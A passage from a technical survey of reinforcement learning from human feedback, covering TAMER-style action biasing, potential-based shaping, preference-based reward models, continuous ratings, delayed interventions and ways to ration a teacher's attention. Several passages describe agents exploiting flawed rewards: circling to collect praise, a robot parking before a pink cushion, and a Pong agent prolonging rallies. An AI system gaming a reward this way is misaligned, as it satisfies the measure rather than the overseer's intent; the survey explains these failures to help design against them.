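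In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) tested the four most successful methods again on Mountain Car and also on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In the table, $\beta$ sets how much influence the feedback model has.

| Method | How it uses the feedback model | Mountain Car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | adds $\beta\hat H(s,a)$ to each reward | better than SARSA(λ) alone | no significant change |
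| Q augmentation | adds $\beta\hat H(s,a)$ to the action values, both for choosing actions and for learning | better than SARSA(λ) alone | better, but behind the two methods below |
| Action biasing | adds $\beta\hat H(s,a)$ to the action values only for choosing actions | among the two best | among the two best |
| Control sharing | takes the action with the highest $\hat H(s,a)$ with probability $\beta$ | among the two best | among the two best |

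On both tasks, action biasing and control sharing beat SARSA(λ) alone and the feedback model alone, over the whole run and at its end. They also worked well over a wider range of $\beta$ than reward shaping did. The methods did better the more directly they influenced the choice of action, and worse the more they interfered with what the agent learned from the reward.

In the charger example, the true action values are 9 for the short route and 7 for the long one. With $\beta = 1$, reward shaping adds the trainer's rating at every step, which raises the totals to 18 and 31 and makes the long route look better. Action biasing adds only the rating for the next step, which gives 18 and 14, so the robot still takes the short route.

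Action biasing can also recover from bad advice. If the trainer recommends the wrong route, the robot tries it and learns its true value from the programmed reward. In most of these experiments $\beta$ shrank after every episode (by 2% each time in the 2010 study), so the advice eventually stopped affecting the robot's choice. Reward shaping with a shrinking $\beta$ can recover too, but the robot first has to unlearn the inflated totals.

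The learner's starting estimates also matter. SARSA(λ) alone did best when every action value started too high, because the agent then tried each action to see whether it was as good as estimated. Almost every combination of SARSA(λ) with advice worked better with low starting values. When the values started high, the agent followed the advice, found that the recommended actions were worth less than estimated, and turned to actions it hadn't tried.

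The 2012 study also let a trainer step in while the agent was already learning from the reward. A $\beta$ that only shrinks wouldn't suit this, since the trainer might return later to correct a new mistake. Knox and Stone instead gave each feature of the state and action a trace that rises during teaching and fades afterwards. The influence of the feedback model is then

$$\beta = c\,\frac{\sum_i e_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

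where $f_i$ is the current strength of feature $i$, $e_i$ is its trace, between 0 and 1, and $c$ is the maximum influence. The model has a strong influence in situations like those the trainer recently taught and little elsewhere.

One of the researchers did the training, in sessions that typically took about 8 minutes for Mountain Car and 15 for cart pole. Action biasing and control sharing both outperformed SARSA(λ) alone. On cart pole, even the weakest combination earned almost twice as much reward as SARSA(λ). But with only three runs per condition, the differences were not statistically significant.

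### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping doesn't have to change which policy is best. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that an extra reward is safe if it equals the change in a *potential*, a fixed number $\Phi(s)$ assigned to each state:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With no discounting, the extra rewards along a run add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. A loop therefore earns no extra reward, because it ends in the state where it began. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, every completed run from the same start gets the same extra total, so the ranking of policies can't change. The ranking also stays the same with discounting, because the intermediate potentials still cancel. Knox and Stone report that this is the only form of fixed shaping reward that guarantees an unchanged set of best policies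 under the theorem's assumptions. Ordinary praise usually doesn't take this form.

The ideal potential for each state on the way to the charger is its true value. The starting point is worth 9, the next two points on the long route are worth 8 and 9, and the charger has a potential of zero because the episode ends there. The first step of the long route has a reward of −1 and lowers the potential by 1, so its shaped reward is −2. The next two steps and the single step of the short route each have a shaped reward of 0. These shaped rewards are the advantages, so the robot can choose correctly by looking only one step ahead.

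It is difficult to get a potential from a trainer who rates actions instead of states. Knox and Stone used the highest predicted feedback in each state, $\Phi(s) = \max_a \hat H(s,a)$, which had little effect on learning. If a trainer gave +1 for the best action in every state, this potential would be about 1 everywhere and would not show which states are closer to the goal. Knox and Stone suggest that trainers mainly compare actions within a state, although the trainers in their study may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use the value of states.

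### How DQN-TAMER mixes the two estimates

DQN-TAMER is action biasing with neural networks. It chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of its two predictions, $\hat Q$ for the programmed reward and $\hat H$ for the feedback:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \big[\alpha_q\,\hat Q(s,a') + \alpha_h\,\hat H(s,a')\big]$$

This is ordinary DQN when $\alpha_h = 0$ and Deep TAMER when $\alpha_q = 0$. Arakawa and colleagues started both weights at 1 and multiplied $\alpha_h$ by 0.9999 after every step, so the feedback's influence halves about every 6,900 steps.

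Combining human feedback with reward helps when the trainer leaves early. In one set of tests, the simulated trainer stopped giving feedback after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the reward, both in the Maze task and in Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination.

But the same weights can give the trainer much more influence in one task than in another. In the Maze, the agent loses 0.01 points per step. A move in the wrong direction usually adds two steps, so the agent loses about 0.02 points, ignoring discounting. The difference between predicted feedback of +1 and −1 is 2, which is a hundred times as large. The feedback's influence would take about 46,000 steps to fall to the same level. In Taxi, the agent loses 1 point per step, so a wrong move loses about 2 points and the two sources start out roughly equal.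 The right weights therefore depend on the size of the rewards as well as how much the designer trusts the trainer.

### A combined design for a fast robot

Suppose a robot makes 30 decisions a second and has a minute to deliver a parcel, which adds up to 1,800 decisions. A trainer watches and presses "good" or "bad", and the robot receives a programmed reward when the parcel arrives. The methods above suggest the following design:

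1. The robot records the time, state and action of each decision. It chooses the action with the highest value of $\hat Q(s,a) + \beta\hat H(s,a)$.
2. When the trainer presses a button, a delay model divides the credit among recent decisions. For lags of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, that means about 18 of them.
3. The feedback model $\hat H$ learns from these credits by supervised learning, without passing any credit further back.
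4. The action values $\hat Q$ learn only from the programmed reward, through SARSA(λ). The discount factor has to be very close to 1, because even 0.999 leaves only 17% of the reward at a distance of 1,800 steps. A factor of 0.9995 leaves 41%.
5. The weight $\beta$ rises in situations the trainer has recently taught and fades elsewhere.

The robot never uses button presses to update $\hat Q$, so it doesn't count the trainer's foresight twice or try to maximise its total praise. The programmed reward covers consequences that the trainer can't see. For example, the trainer may praise a shortcut across a rug whose fibres clog the wheels and delay the delivery 40 seconds later. At first the robot will probably take the shortcut, but it can learn from late deliveries, through $\hat Q$, that this is a mistake. It will then avoid the rug once $\beta$ has fallen far enough. If the trainer keeps praising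 the shortcut, though, $\beta$ will stay high and the robot may keep taking it.

Knox and Stone tested all five parts together with a live trainer in their 2012 experiments, but the only trainer was one of the researchers, and Mountain Car's decisions were about 150 milliseconds apart instead of 33. Arakawa and colleagues tested a similar combination with neural networks, though their main comparisons used a simulated trainer and a weight that faded on a fixed schedule. Neither study isolated the delay model's contribution or corrected for a trainer whose standards rise as the robot improves.

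The design also needs a programmed reward, which many tasks taught by people don't have. The trainer could supply that reward too, by rating the finished delivery with a separate button. Those ratings would go to $\hat Q$ as rewards, while ordinary presses would still go to $\hat H$. The trainer's choice of button would then determine whether the robot passes credit back to earlier decisions, but neither study tested this arrangement.

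## Judging stretches of behaviour and training a model to judge the rest

A trainer who can't keep up with a fast robot can still watch two short recordings of it and pick the better one. These choices can train a *reward model*, which predicts how good each step is. The reward model then scores everything the robot does, including what nobody watches, and the robot learns from the scores as it would from a programmed reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works on much more complex tasks than people had taught by feedback before.

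### From one choice to a score for each step

The usual way to learn from such choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely one item is to beat the other. Chess ratings use the same idea. The score of a segment $\sigma$ is the sum of its predicted step rewards $\hat r$:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

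The left side is the probability that the teacher prefers the first segment. It equals the sigmoid of the first segment's sum minus the second's, so equal sums give 50% and a difference of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the teacher's choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the teacher compares two clips of the robot that can only drive forward or spin. The first has three forward steps and one spin, and the second has one forward step and three spins. If the reward model currently gives 0.5 to a forward step and 0 to a spin, the clips' scores sum to 1.5 and 0.5, and the predicted probability that the teacher will choose the first clip is 0.73. The teacher chooses it, so the prediction was 0.27 too low. Training therefore raises the score of every step in the first clip by 0.27 times the learning rate and lowers the score of every step in the second by the same amount.

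| Action | Times in the chosen clip | Times in the other clip | Net push | New score (step size 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 3 | 1 | +0.54 | 0.77 |
| Spin | 1 | 3 | −0.54 | −0.27 |

The predicted probability of the teacher's choice rises to 89%. If the teacher had chosen the second clip, the push on each step would have been 0.73 in the other direction, so choices the model predicted as less likely change it more.

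Every step in a clip gets the same push, including the single spin in the chosen clip. The two actions get different scores only because they occur in different proportions in the two clips. Comparisons, like total scores, therefore can't separate actions that always occur together. Shorter clips help because fewer steps share each push. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compared full runs instead of segments and suggests that the harder credit assignment explains some of the noise in its results.

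### What the sum leaves out

The formula gives every step equal weight and ignores the order of events. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops the equal weighting and multiplies each step's reward by an importance weight derived from expert demonstrations.

Comparisons of equally long clips also can't reveal whether the model adds a constant to every step's reward, because the constant changes both totals by the same amount. The constant matters if runs can end at different times. For example, if a robot receives a reward of -1 for each step until it reaches its goal, adding 2 makes each step's reward 1, so the robot gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from all their tasks, mainly so that the learner couldn't infer the goal from when a run ended, and this also prevents the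 problem.

The sum also doesn't account for where a clip starts and ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two fast cars. One is heading straight for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and the other scrapes a wall while escaping a crash. Only the second car has lost any reward, so the first has the higher sum, but most people would probably choose the second.

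They propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, or how much it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have predictable results, this is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big]$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best policy. Suppose again that each step costs 1, and compare a clip of two steps toward the goal with a clip of two steps directly away from it. Both sums are −2, so the usual formula predicts an even split. The regrets are 0 and 4, because the robot in the second clip has used two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the first clip.

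The researchers tested both models on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The average prediction error, measured as the negative log of the probability given to each choice, was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the sum model, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. The regret model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 57%, and the sum model about 54%. Regret describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. Both led to nearly optimal policies when the training sets were large, but regret did so more often when they were small.

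To judge regret, a teacher must be able to recognise optimal behaviour. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) make the weaker assumption that people add up the rewards they see and then estimate how well the agent would do if it carried on in the same way. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explains that the plain sum of rewards remains attractive because it is simpler to use and much research builds on it.

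Instructions may also bring people's choices closer to those predicted by summing rewards over a clip. Christiano and colleagues told their paid labellers, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." This discourages labellers from considering later consequences, as TAMER relies on its trainers to do, and leaves the reinforcement-learning method to credit earlier decisions for later events.

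If people use foresight anyway, a model that assumes a plain sum will learn something closer to each step's advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a learner treats these advantages as rewards. In the charger example, adding them up still led to the right route, but the unknown constant can change that result. When each step has a reward of −1, the advantages around a four-step loop add up to −4. If the model adds 1.5 to every step, each lap totals +2 and the robot has a reason to keep circling.

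### Five hours of judgement for 900 hours of play

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The learner never saw the real reward. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A typical comparison took three to five seconds.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a clip | 15 to 60 | 25 |
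| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Result with human comparisons | close to learning from the real reward | substantial learning on most games, usually below the real reward |

On one robot task, Ant, people's choices worked better than the same number of choices by a program that knew the real reward. The researchers had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be a useful hint. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing another car, and the agent did better than the same kind of learner trained on the real score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

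The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, using 900 comparisons in under an hour. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run, and the researchers labelled the comparisons themselves for two of the eight robot tasks and for the backflips. The evidence that the method works is strong, but the exact rankings could easily change with another run.

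The reward model saves a slow teacher a great deal of time. Each Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The 5,500 comparisons took around five hours and covered at most 275,000 of those steps, or about 0.5%, and the reward model scored the rest.

Comparing clips also made better use of the teacher's time than comparing single frames. In tests on the robot tasks, the model learned much less from single-frame comparisons than from the same number of clip comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time had begun to grow in proportion to clip length.

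### When the policy outgrows its reward model

A reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips it learned from. Training the policy favours whatever behaviour the model scores highly, which can lead to behaviour that no teacher has judged.

Suppose a robot is learning to follow a pink ball, and the ball is the only pink object in every clip. A reward model that gives high scores for "pink in the middle of the image" fits all the comparisons. If the robot later finds a pink cushion, it can stop in front of it and collect high scores. At 30 decisions a second, the robot will make 108,000 decisions in an hour, and the model may wrongly reward all of them before the teacher looks again. A single clip of the robot beside the cushion could correct the mistake, but only if the teacher sees it.

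Christiano and colleagues found a real case in Pong when they trained the reward model only on clips from the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Human error was not the cause, because a program that knew the real score made all the comparisons in this test. The model had learned only part of the reward, probably because an untrained player loses many points and wins few.

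To fix this, they kept asking people for comparisons throughout training. In the Atari experiments, the rate of questions fell to about a tenth of its starting level, and the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 answers. The researchers also trained three reward models and asked people about the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. This method helped less reliably, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) starts the agent off with expert demonstrations, so the first clips people judge already show reasonable play.

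Assmus and colleagues avoid the problem by not using a reward model. Their method, SP3O, collects several judgements on each pair of segments and uses the share of votes for each segment to estimate the difference in their totals. It then uses these estimates to adjust the policy directly. In most of their tests on simulated robots and a language model, SP3O did better than three other methods that don't use a reward model, especially on long tasks. Medium-length segments worked best. But SP3O needs new judgements whenever the policy has changed substantially, so a slow teacher loses much of the saving that a reward model would provide.

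### Leaving the credit undivided

A reward model can also mislead the learner about behaviour the model has seen. It is trained only on the sums of its scores over segments, but the learner uses its scores for single steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that many sets of step scores fit the same choices equally well, and that the learner learns from whichever set the model happens to produce.

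PAWS therefore adds up the step scores over a recorded segment instead of using them separately, and trains the policy to copy every action in the segment with a weight that grows exponentially with the total. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons each, its average success rate was 78%. When the researchers used the same kind of model to weight each step by its own score, the average was 67% with a simple network and 63% with a larger one. Ten people also supplied 50 comparisons each on two of the tasks. PAWS reached 82% to 86% on opening a door, compared with 77% for the best alternative, but it led by just one or two percentage points on pressing a button.

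The researchers had recorded the segments from four policies of different skill, so the steps within a segment were usually about equally good, and giving them equal credit lost little. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less suited to segments that mix good and bad actions. For example, if a fast robot drove well for two seconds apart from one bad turn, PAWS would copy the turn along with the rest.

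### Rating continuously, then handing over to a model

Comparing clips takes the teacher's attention away from the live agent. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) instead had 50 people watch an agent as it learned and rate it continuously by moving a mouse over a scale from bad to good. The agent played a version of Bowling, searched for treasure in a partly hidden maze, and chased a programmed opponent in hide-and-seek.

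Every step gets a rating, so the program doesn't have to interpret silence. To allow for the raters' delay, it moves all the ratings back by two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other games. The researchers chose these fixed delays by trying the games themselves. A fixed delay is more reasonable here than with button presses, because the mouse usually moves gradually and neighbouring steps get similar ratings. But it won't suit all raters equally. People with quicker reflexes tended to train better hide-and-seek agents, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these people's ratings matched the right moments more closely.

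GUIDE adds the ratings to the game's own reward, even though this kind of reward shaping can make an agent go in circles to collect praise. Two of the games happened to deduct 1 point per step. A rating could be at most +1, so if the program added the ratings without rescaling them, the agent could never make a net gain by going in circles.

While the person rates the agent, a second network learns to predict the ratings. After ten minutes the person stops, and the network supplies the ratings for another ten. In the maze and hide-and-seek games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than the same learner's without human ratings, and GUIDE reached that learner's level in half the time. Its average over all 50 people was up to 40 points above an updated Deep TAMER's. In Bowling all the methods performed about equally.

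GUIDE and Deep TAMER differed in the form of feedback, the handling of delay and the use of the game's reward, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. Zhang and colleagues also didn't run GUIDE without the stand-in network after the person stopped giving feedback, so it's hard to tell how much the network contributed.

### Turning drifting scores into comparisons

The stand-in network has to predict ratings from people whose standards change. Suppose a person rates exploring the maze +0.6 in the first minute, when the alternative is standing still, rated +0.1. In the eighth minute the same person rates exploring −0.2, because the agent could be walking to the treasure, rated +0.7. A network that fits the raw numbers averages the two ratings of exploring to +0.2. Comparisons between nearby moments instead show that exploring is better than standing still and that walking to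 the treasure is better than exploring, which are both correct and consistent with each other.

Pref-GUIDE's five-second windows use this idea. Ji and Chen reused the ratings from the GUIDE study. Their program treats two ratings as a tie if they differ by less than 5% of the scale, then trains a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. At one rating every half-second, ten minutes give 1,200 scores and nearly 11,000 different pairs, although the pairs contain no more information than the scores. Removing either the short window or the allowance for ties made the agents perform worse.

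A second version also deals with differences between people. All 50 people's reward models vote on each pair, and the share of votes becomes the label for training a new reward model. After the people stopped rating, tests continued for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other games, and this version did best overall. In the maze and hide-and-seek games, it also beat a detailed reward that experts had designed. Ji and Chen show these differences only as learning curves and don't state their size.

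Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that most people share. If nearly everyone overrates an agent that looks busy, the final model will too. Voting also requires 50 teachers, so someone training a robot alone can't use it.

### A takeover as late feedback

A person supervising a robot can also take over the controls. This shows the robot what to do next and implies that something went wrong earlier. In *imitation learning*, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions, the usual method uses only what the expert does after taking over. For example, if the expert grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid trees but not how to stay on the road.

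*Correct Me if I am Wrong* (Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) lets the teacher mark bad behaviour directly. Each attempt starts with the label "good", and pressing a button changes the label for all later steps until the teacher presses it again. The robot does not learn from steps labelled "bad". One press can therefore label hundreds of steps, but a late press mislabels some. The robot acted 20 times a second, so a press that comes half a second late leaves ten bad steps labelled "good".

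Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, try to work out which earlier steps led to a takeover. They assume that the expert has a cost in mind for each action, $c^*(s,a)$, and takes over when the total cost of roughly the last $w$ steps passes a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c^*(s_i,a_i) > \alpha$$

An expert with a higher threshold takes over later. If each step of drifting out of the lane has a cost of 0.1, an expert with a threshold of 1 takes over just after ten steps, and one with a threshold of 2 just after twenty.

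In the method, called LfDI, the expert rates how late each takeover was on a scale from 1 to 4. A 1 means that the car had made only a minor mistake, a 2 that it would have crashed within ten steps or was otherwise doing badly, a 3 that it was about to crash, and a 4 that the expert was too late to save it. This rating serves as $\alpha$. Experts can give their ratings after the drive.

The program then compares pairs of driving windows. It concludes that a window that ended in a takeover had a higher cost than an uninterrupted one if the takeover window's threshold was equal or higher. For example, a window that ended in a takeover at threshold 2 must have had a cost above 2, while an uninterrupted window at threshold 1 had a cost of at most 1. But a takeover at threshold 1 and an uninterrupted window at threshold 3 can't be ranked, because their costs could be 1.5 and 2.5 or the other way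 round.

These comparisons train a cost function with the Bradley–Terry formula, using costs in place of rewards. Ordinary driving occurs in both kinds of window, so its effects mostly cancel. Drifting occurs mainly before takeovers, so it gets a high cost. The policy then learns to copy the expert's actions and to avoid high-cost actions everywhere else.

Human experts supervised a simulated car on three kinds of road. The table shows how often the trained car's runs ended in failure, which includes crashing, leaving the road and driving on the wrong side.

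| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 24% | 40% |
| Copying the expert's takeovers (HG-DAgger) | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Human comparisons of clips | 83% | 32% | 46% |
| Learning from fixed windows before takeovers (EIL) | 100% | 30% | 44% |

The improvement was large on the highway, moderate at the roundabout and small at the intersection, where other cars often blocked the road. The highway experiment also had the most takeovers, more than 2,200. The clip method used at least as many human judgements as LfDI had takeovers, but LfDI gets far more comparisons from the same number of judgements because it can pair each takeover with many uninterrupted windows. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many experts took part.

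The researchers tried labelling every step in a fixed window, the last 30 steps before a takeover, as bad. This worked poorly on the highway because such windows contain both good and bad driving. Comparing windows wasn't enough by itself either, so LfDI also adds random errors to the expert's recorded actions and trains the cost function to predict the size of each error. This gives the cost function some direct information about single actions. Without this training, 99% of highway runs ended in failure.

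The experts' accounts of their delays mattered too. During the drives, the researchers gave the experts a target threshold that rose as the car improved, to imitate people's growing trust in it. When LfDI used these targets instead of the experts' own answers, the failure rate on the highway rose from 34% to 58%. Experts sometimes delayed deliberately to see whether the car would recover by itself.

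## Slowing the learner and choosing what the teacher sees

Most of the methods described so far take the pace of teaching as given and try to get more out of the feedback that arrives. Designers can also change the interaction without changing the learning rule. An agent can slow down when it needs help, or a teacher can replay a run afterwards and judge only the decisions that matter.

### An agent that waits when it is unsure

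Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016), in *A Need for Speed*, had people train a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog's program kept a probability for each task the trainer might have in mind, and followed the best policy for the likeliest one. It set the dog's speed from the entropy of the next action:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ is the best one, given all the feedback so far. The time between actions, in seconds, was

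$$T = 0.5 + \frac{1.5}{1+e^{-10(H-0.5)}}$$

| What the program believes about the next action | Entropy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| One action is certainly best | 0 | 0.51 |
| 90% for one action, 10% for another | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| 50% for each of two actions | 0.69 | 1.81 |
| 25% for each of four actions | 1.39 | 2.00 |

The rule measures the dog's uncertainty about which action to take, which can differ from its uncertainty about the task. In a long hallway, the dog may not know which room the trainer wants, but it can still hurry if every possible task requires leaving by the same exit.

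Sixty people recruited online each trained two dogs on the same three tasks. Each dog was always fast (0.5 seconds per step), always slow (2 seconds), adaptive, or adaptive with an explanation of why its speed changed. The adaptive dog learned in significantly less time than the slow dog and with significantly fewer actions than the fast one. It was not significantly slower to train than the fast dog, and people succeeded about equally often with all three. Peng and colleagues write that the adaptive dog "dominates" the others, but their tests support only the more modest claim that it was about as quick to train as the fast dog and needed about as few actions as the slow one.

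People responded to a larger share of the adaptive dog's actions when it was moving slowly. This may be partly because an unsure dog makes more mistakes, although people also gave more feedback at slower speeds in an earlier test with fixed speeds. Of those who had a preference, 73% chose the constant-speed dog over the adaptive one because they found it easier to predict or control.

Explaining the changes in speed led people to give more feedback, but the dog didn't learn noticeably better. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) reports a more worrying result from 51 Tetris trainers. Trainers who saw a graph of the agent's uncertainty gave almost five times as much feedback as trainers with no graph. Their agents cleared an average of 645 lines per game, compared with 927 for the agents of trainers with no graph and 1,242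 for those whose trainers saw a graph of past scores. These differences weren't statistically significant, but the extra feedback clearly didn't bring a matching improvement. Li and colleagues suspect that people were trying to lower the uncertainty bar, which measured how far the current situation was from ones that had already received feedback. Feedback lowered the bar by the same amount however carefully the trainer chose it.

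A fast robot could save its teacher a lot of time by slowing down only when it is unsure. At 2 seconds per decision, the parcel robot's one-minute delivery would take an hour. If the robot slowed down for only 5% of its decisions, the delivery would take about four minutes.

### Going back to the right moment

A teacher who can rewind the learner doesn't need to react in time. In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, Burn, Crabbe and Hwa tested this with Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. A person watched the agent learn and could pause it at any point, step back through up to 50 earlier states, even if the frog had just died, and take control from there. Rewinding also restored the agent's weights to their earlier values, erasing whatever the agent had learned since then.

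The 49 teachers were college students, most of whom knew nothing about reinforcement learning. Each had ten minutes and a budget of 5,000 actions. The agent then continued learning alone. The table shows the average reward per episode after training.

| Source of advice | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 26.4 |
| People using the rewind tool | 41.0 |
| Three methods with a trained program as teacher | 41.8 to 44.8 |

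Ten minutes of human help was therefore almost as useful as advice from a program that had already mastered the game. But nobody taught without the rewind tool, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from rewinding. The students also showed the agent what to do, which gives it more information than evaluating what it had done.

Rewinding let even a slow teacher choose the right starting point, but teachers still had to play at the game's speed once they took over. Whenever they pressed nothing, the program recorded "do nothing" as their advice and deducted it from their budget.

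Choosing a state by hand removes the need to guess which moment the teacher meant. Rewinding can also help a teacher find out what caused an outcome by testing a single decision, which a button press can't do. If a frog dies in the river, for example, the teacher can go back ten steps and try another route. If the frog still dies, the fatal mistake may have come earlier. Burn and colleagues didn't study this use of their tool.

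### Marking good and bad stretches of a recording

In some tasks, a teacher can replay what happened but can't restart from an earlier state. In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues used recordings to teach a program to control five soldiers against five enemies in a strategy game that was too fast for live feedback. People scrolled back and forth through a battle and could mark any action available to a soldier as good or bad, including actions it hadn't taken. Training then aimed to make the good actions likely and the bad ones unlikely, and could combine this with practice on the game's own reward.

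The researchers tested the marks from four people with and without 100 practice battles. Each score is the number of hit points the winning side had left, made negative if the program lost.

| Map | Marks given | Score from marks alone | Score after 100 practice battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | – | −79 |
| 1 | 33 | 160 | 161 |
| 1 | 115 | −96 | 93 |
| 2 | none | – | −34 |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 88 |
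| 2 | 91 | 64 | 119 |

Practice alone had reached only −7 and 12 after 500 battles. On the first map, 33 marks from one person led to far better results than 115 from another, so the choice and quality of marks can matter more than their number.

In the live study, nine of the ten participants reached a score of 50 when the program learned only from their marks, and six did when it also practised. Participants had to wait while the program practised, for three to seven minutes at a time. Most gave only about half as many marks with this version.

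Marking a stretch of decisions is quicker than marking them one at a time. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum had the teacher cut a run into good and bad stretches. In a grid task, about two cuts on average were enough to label all eight steps of a run. The program also chose which run to show. For each decision, it estimated how much a "good" label and a "bad" label would each change its beliefs about the reward, and weighted each change by how likely that label was. It showed the run with the highest total, giving slightly less weight to later steps.

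This method learned much faster than one that showed the teacher random runs. It also learned more per unit of effort than a method that asked for the right action in uncertain states, assuming that making a cut takes as much effort as demonstrating an action. The teacher was a program that always knew the best action, so Cui and Niekum's main results don't show how accurately people would place the cuts.

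### Twenty judgements for a thousand decisions

A teacher who can judge only a few decisions should spend that time where a judgement could change the result. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, measured the *importance* of a state by the difference between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In the five-room task, the room with the key has an importance of 1, because taking the key is worth 1 and leaving it is worth 0. In every other room, both walls are equally good, so the importance is 0.

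They tested this on Pac-Man with a trained program as the teacher. The teacher could suggest an action 1,000 times, about half the number of steps in one good game. For the more capable of two kinds of student, giving all the advice at the start made no significant difference to learning. Giving the same amount only in important states helped, and giving it only when the student was about to make a mistake in an important state helped more. This last method required the student to announce each action before taking it.

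Suppose a robot makes 1,000 decisions in a run, 10 of which are harmful mistakes, and a teacher has time to judge 20. The robot can choose the 20 at random from the whole run or from a smaller group it has flagged. The group sizes below are invented for illustration.

| Where the 20 decisions come from | Decisions in the group | Mistakes in the group | Mistakes found, on average | Chance of finding any | Mistakes that can't be found |
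|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 1,000 | 10 | 0.2 | 18% | 0 |
| Decisions flagged as uncertain | 200 | 6 | 0.6 | 47% | 4 |
| Decisions flagged as important | 100 | 8 | 1.6 | 84% | 2 |
| Decisions flagged as both | 25 | 5 | 4 | almost 100% | 5 |

Targeting makes a judgement up to 20 times as productive here. The price is that the teacher never sees mistakes outside the flagged group.

The robot also needs good action values to know which decisions are important, but it is still learning them. Its estimates may all start at zero, which makes every decision look equally unimportant. The teacher could choose the decisions instead, but would then have to watch the robot constantly. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) points out that people can't be expected to do this, and measures the trade-off in Pac-Man, again with a program as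 the teacher.

When the teacher chose the moments, the student averaged 3,056 points after 200 games, compared with 2,688 for the next best method. But the teacher had to check about 72,000 states, against at most 6,400 when the student chose when to ask. At one second per state, a person would need about 20 hours in the first case and under two in the second.

Amir and colleagues then combined the two approaches. The student alerted the teacher in states it estimated to be important, and the teacher decided whether to give advice. Scores were about the same as with constant monitoring, and the teacher checked 11% fewer states. The reduction was larger when the student had practised more beforehand, probably because its estimates of importance were better.

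Having the student call for the teacher's attention when it was uncertain worked worse than having it call at random. Uncertainty was measured by how close together the student's action values were, but close values can also mean that the choice doesn't matter. Amir and colleagues expect uncertainty to be more useful in tasks where few mistakes are irreversible, unlike Pac-Man, where a single wrong turn can end the game.

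### What silence means

Teachers also sometimes withhold feedback, for different reasons. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) sorted 227 people by how they had trained a virtual dog. Of these, 125 usually praised correct actions but said nothing about wrong ones, 93 usually responded to both, six mainly punished mistakes, and three rarely responded at all. For more than half of these trainers, silence therefore meant disapproval, whereas for the Tetris trainers who stopped once they were satisfied, it meant nearly the opposite.

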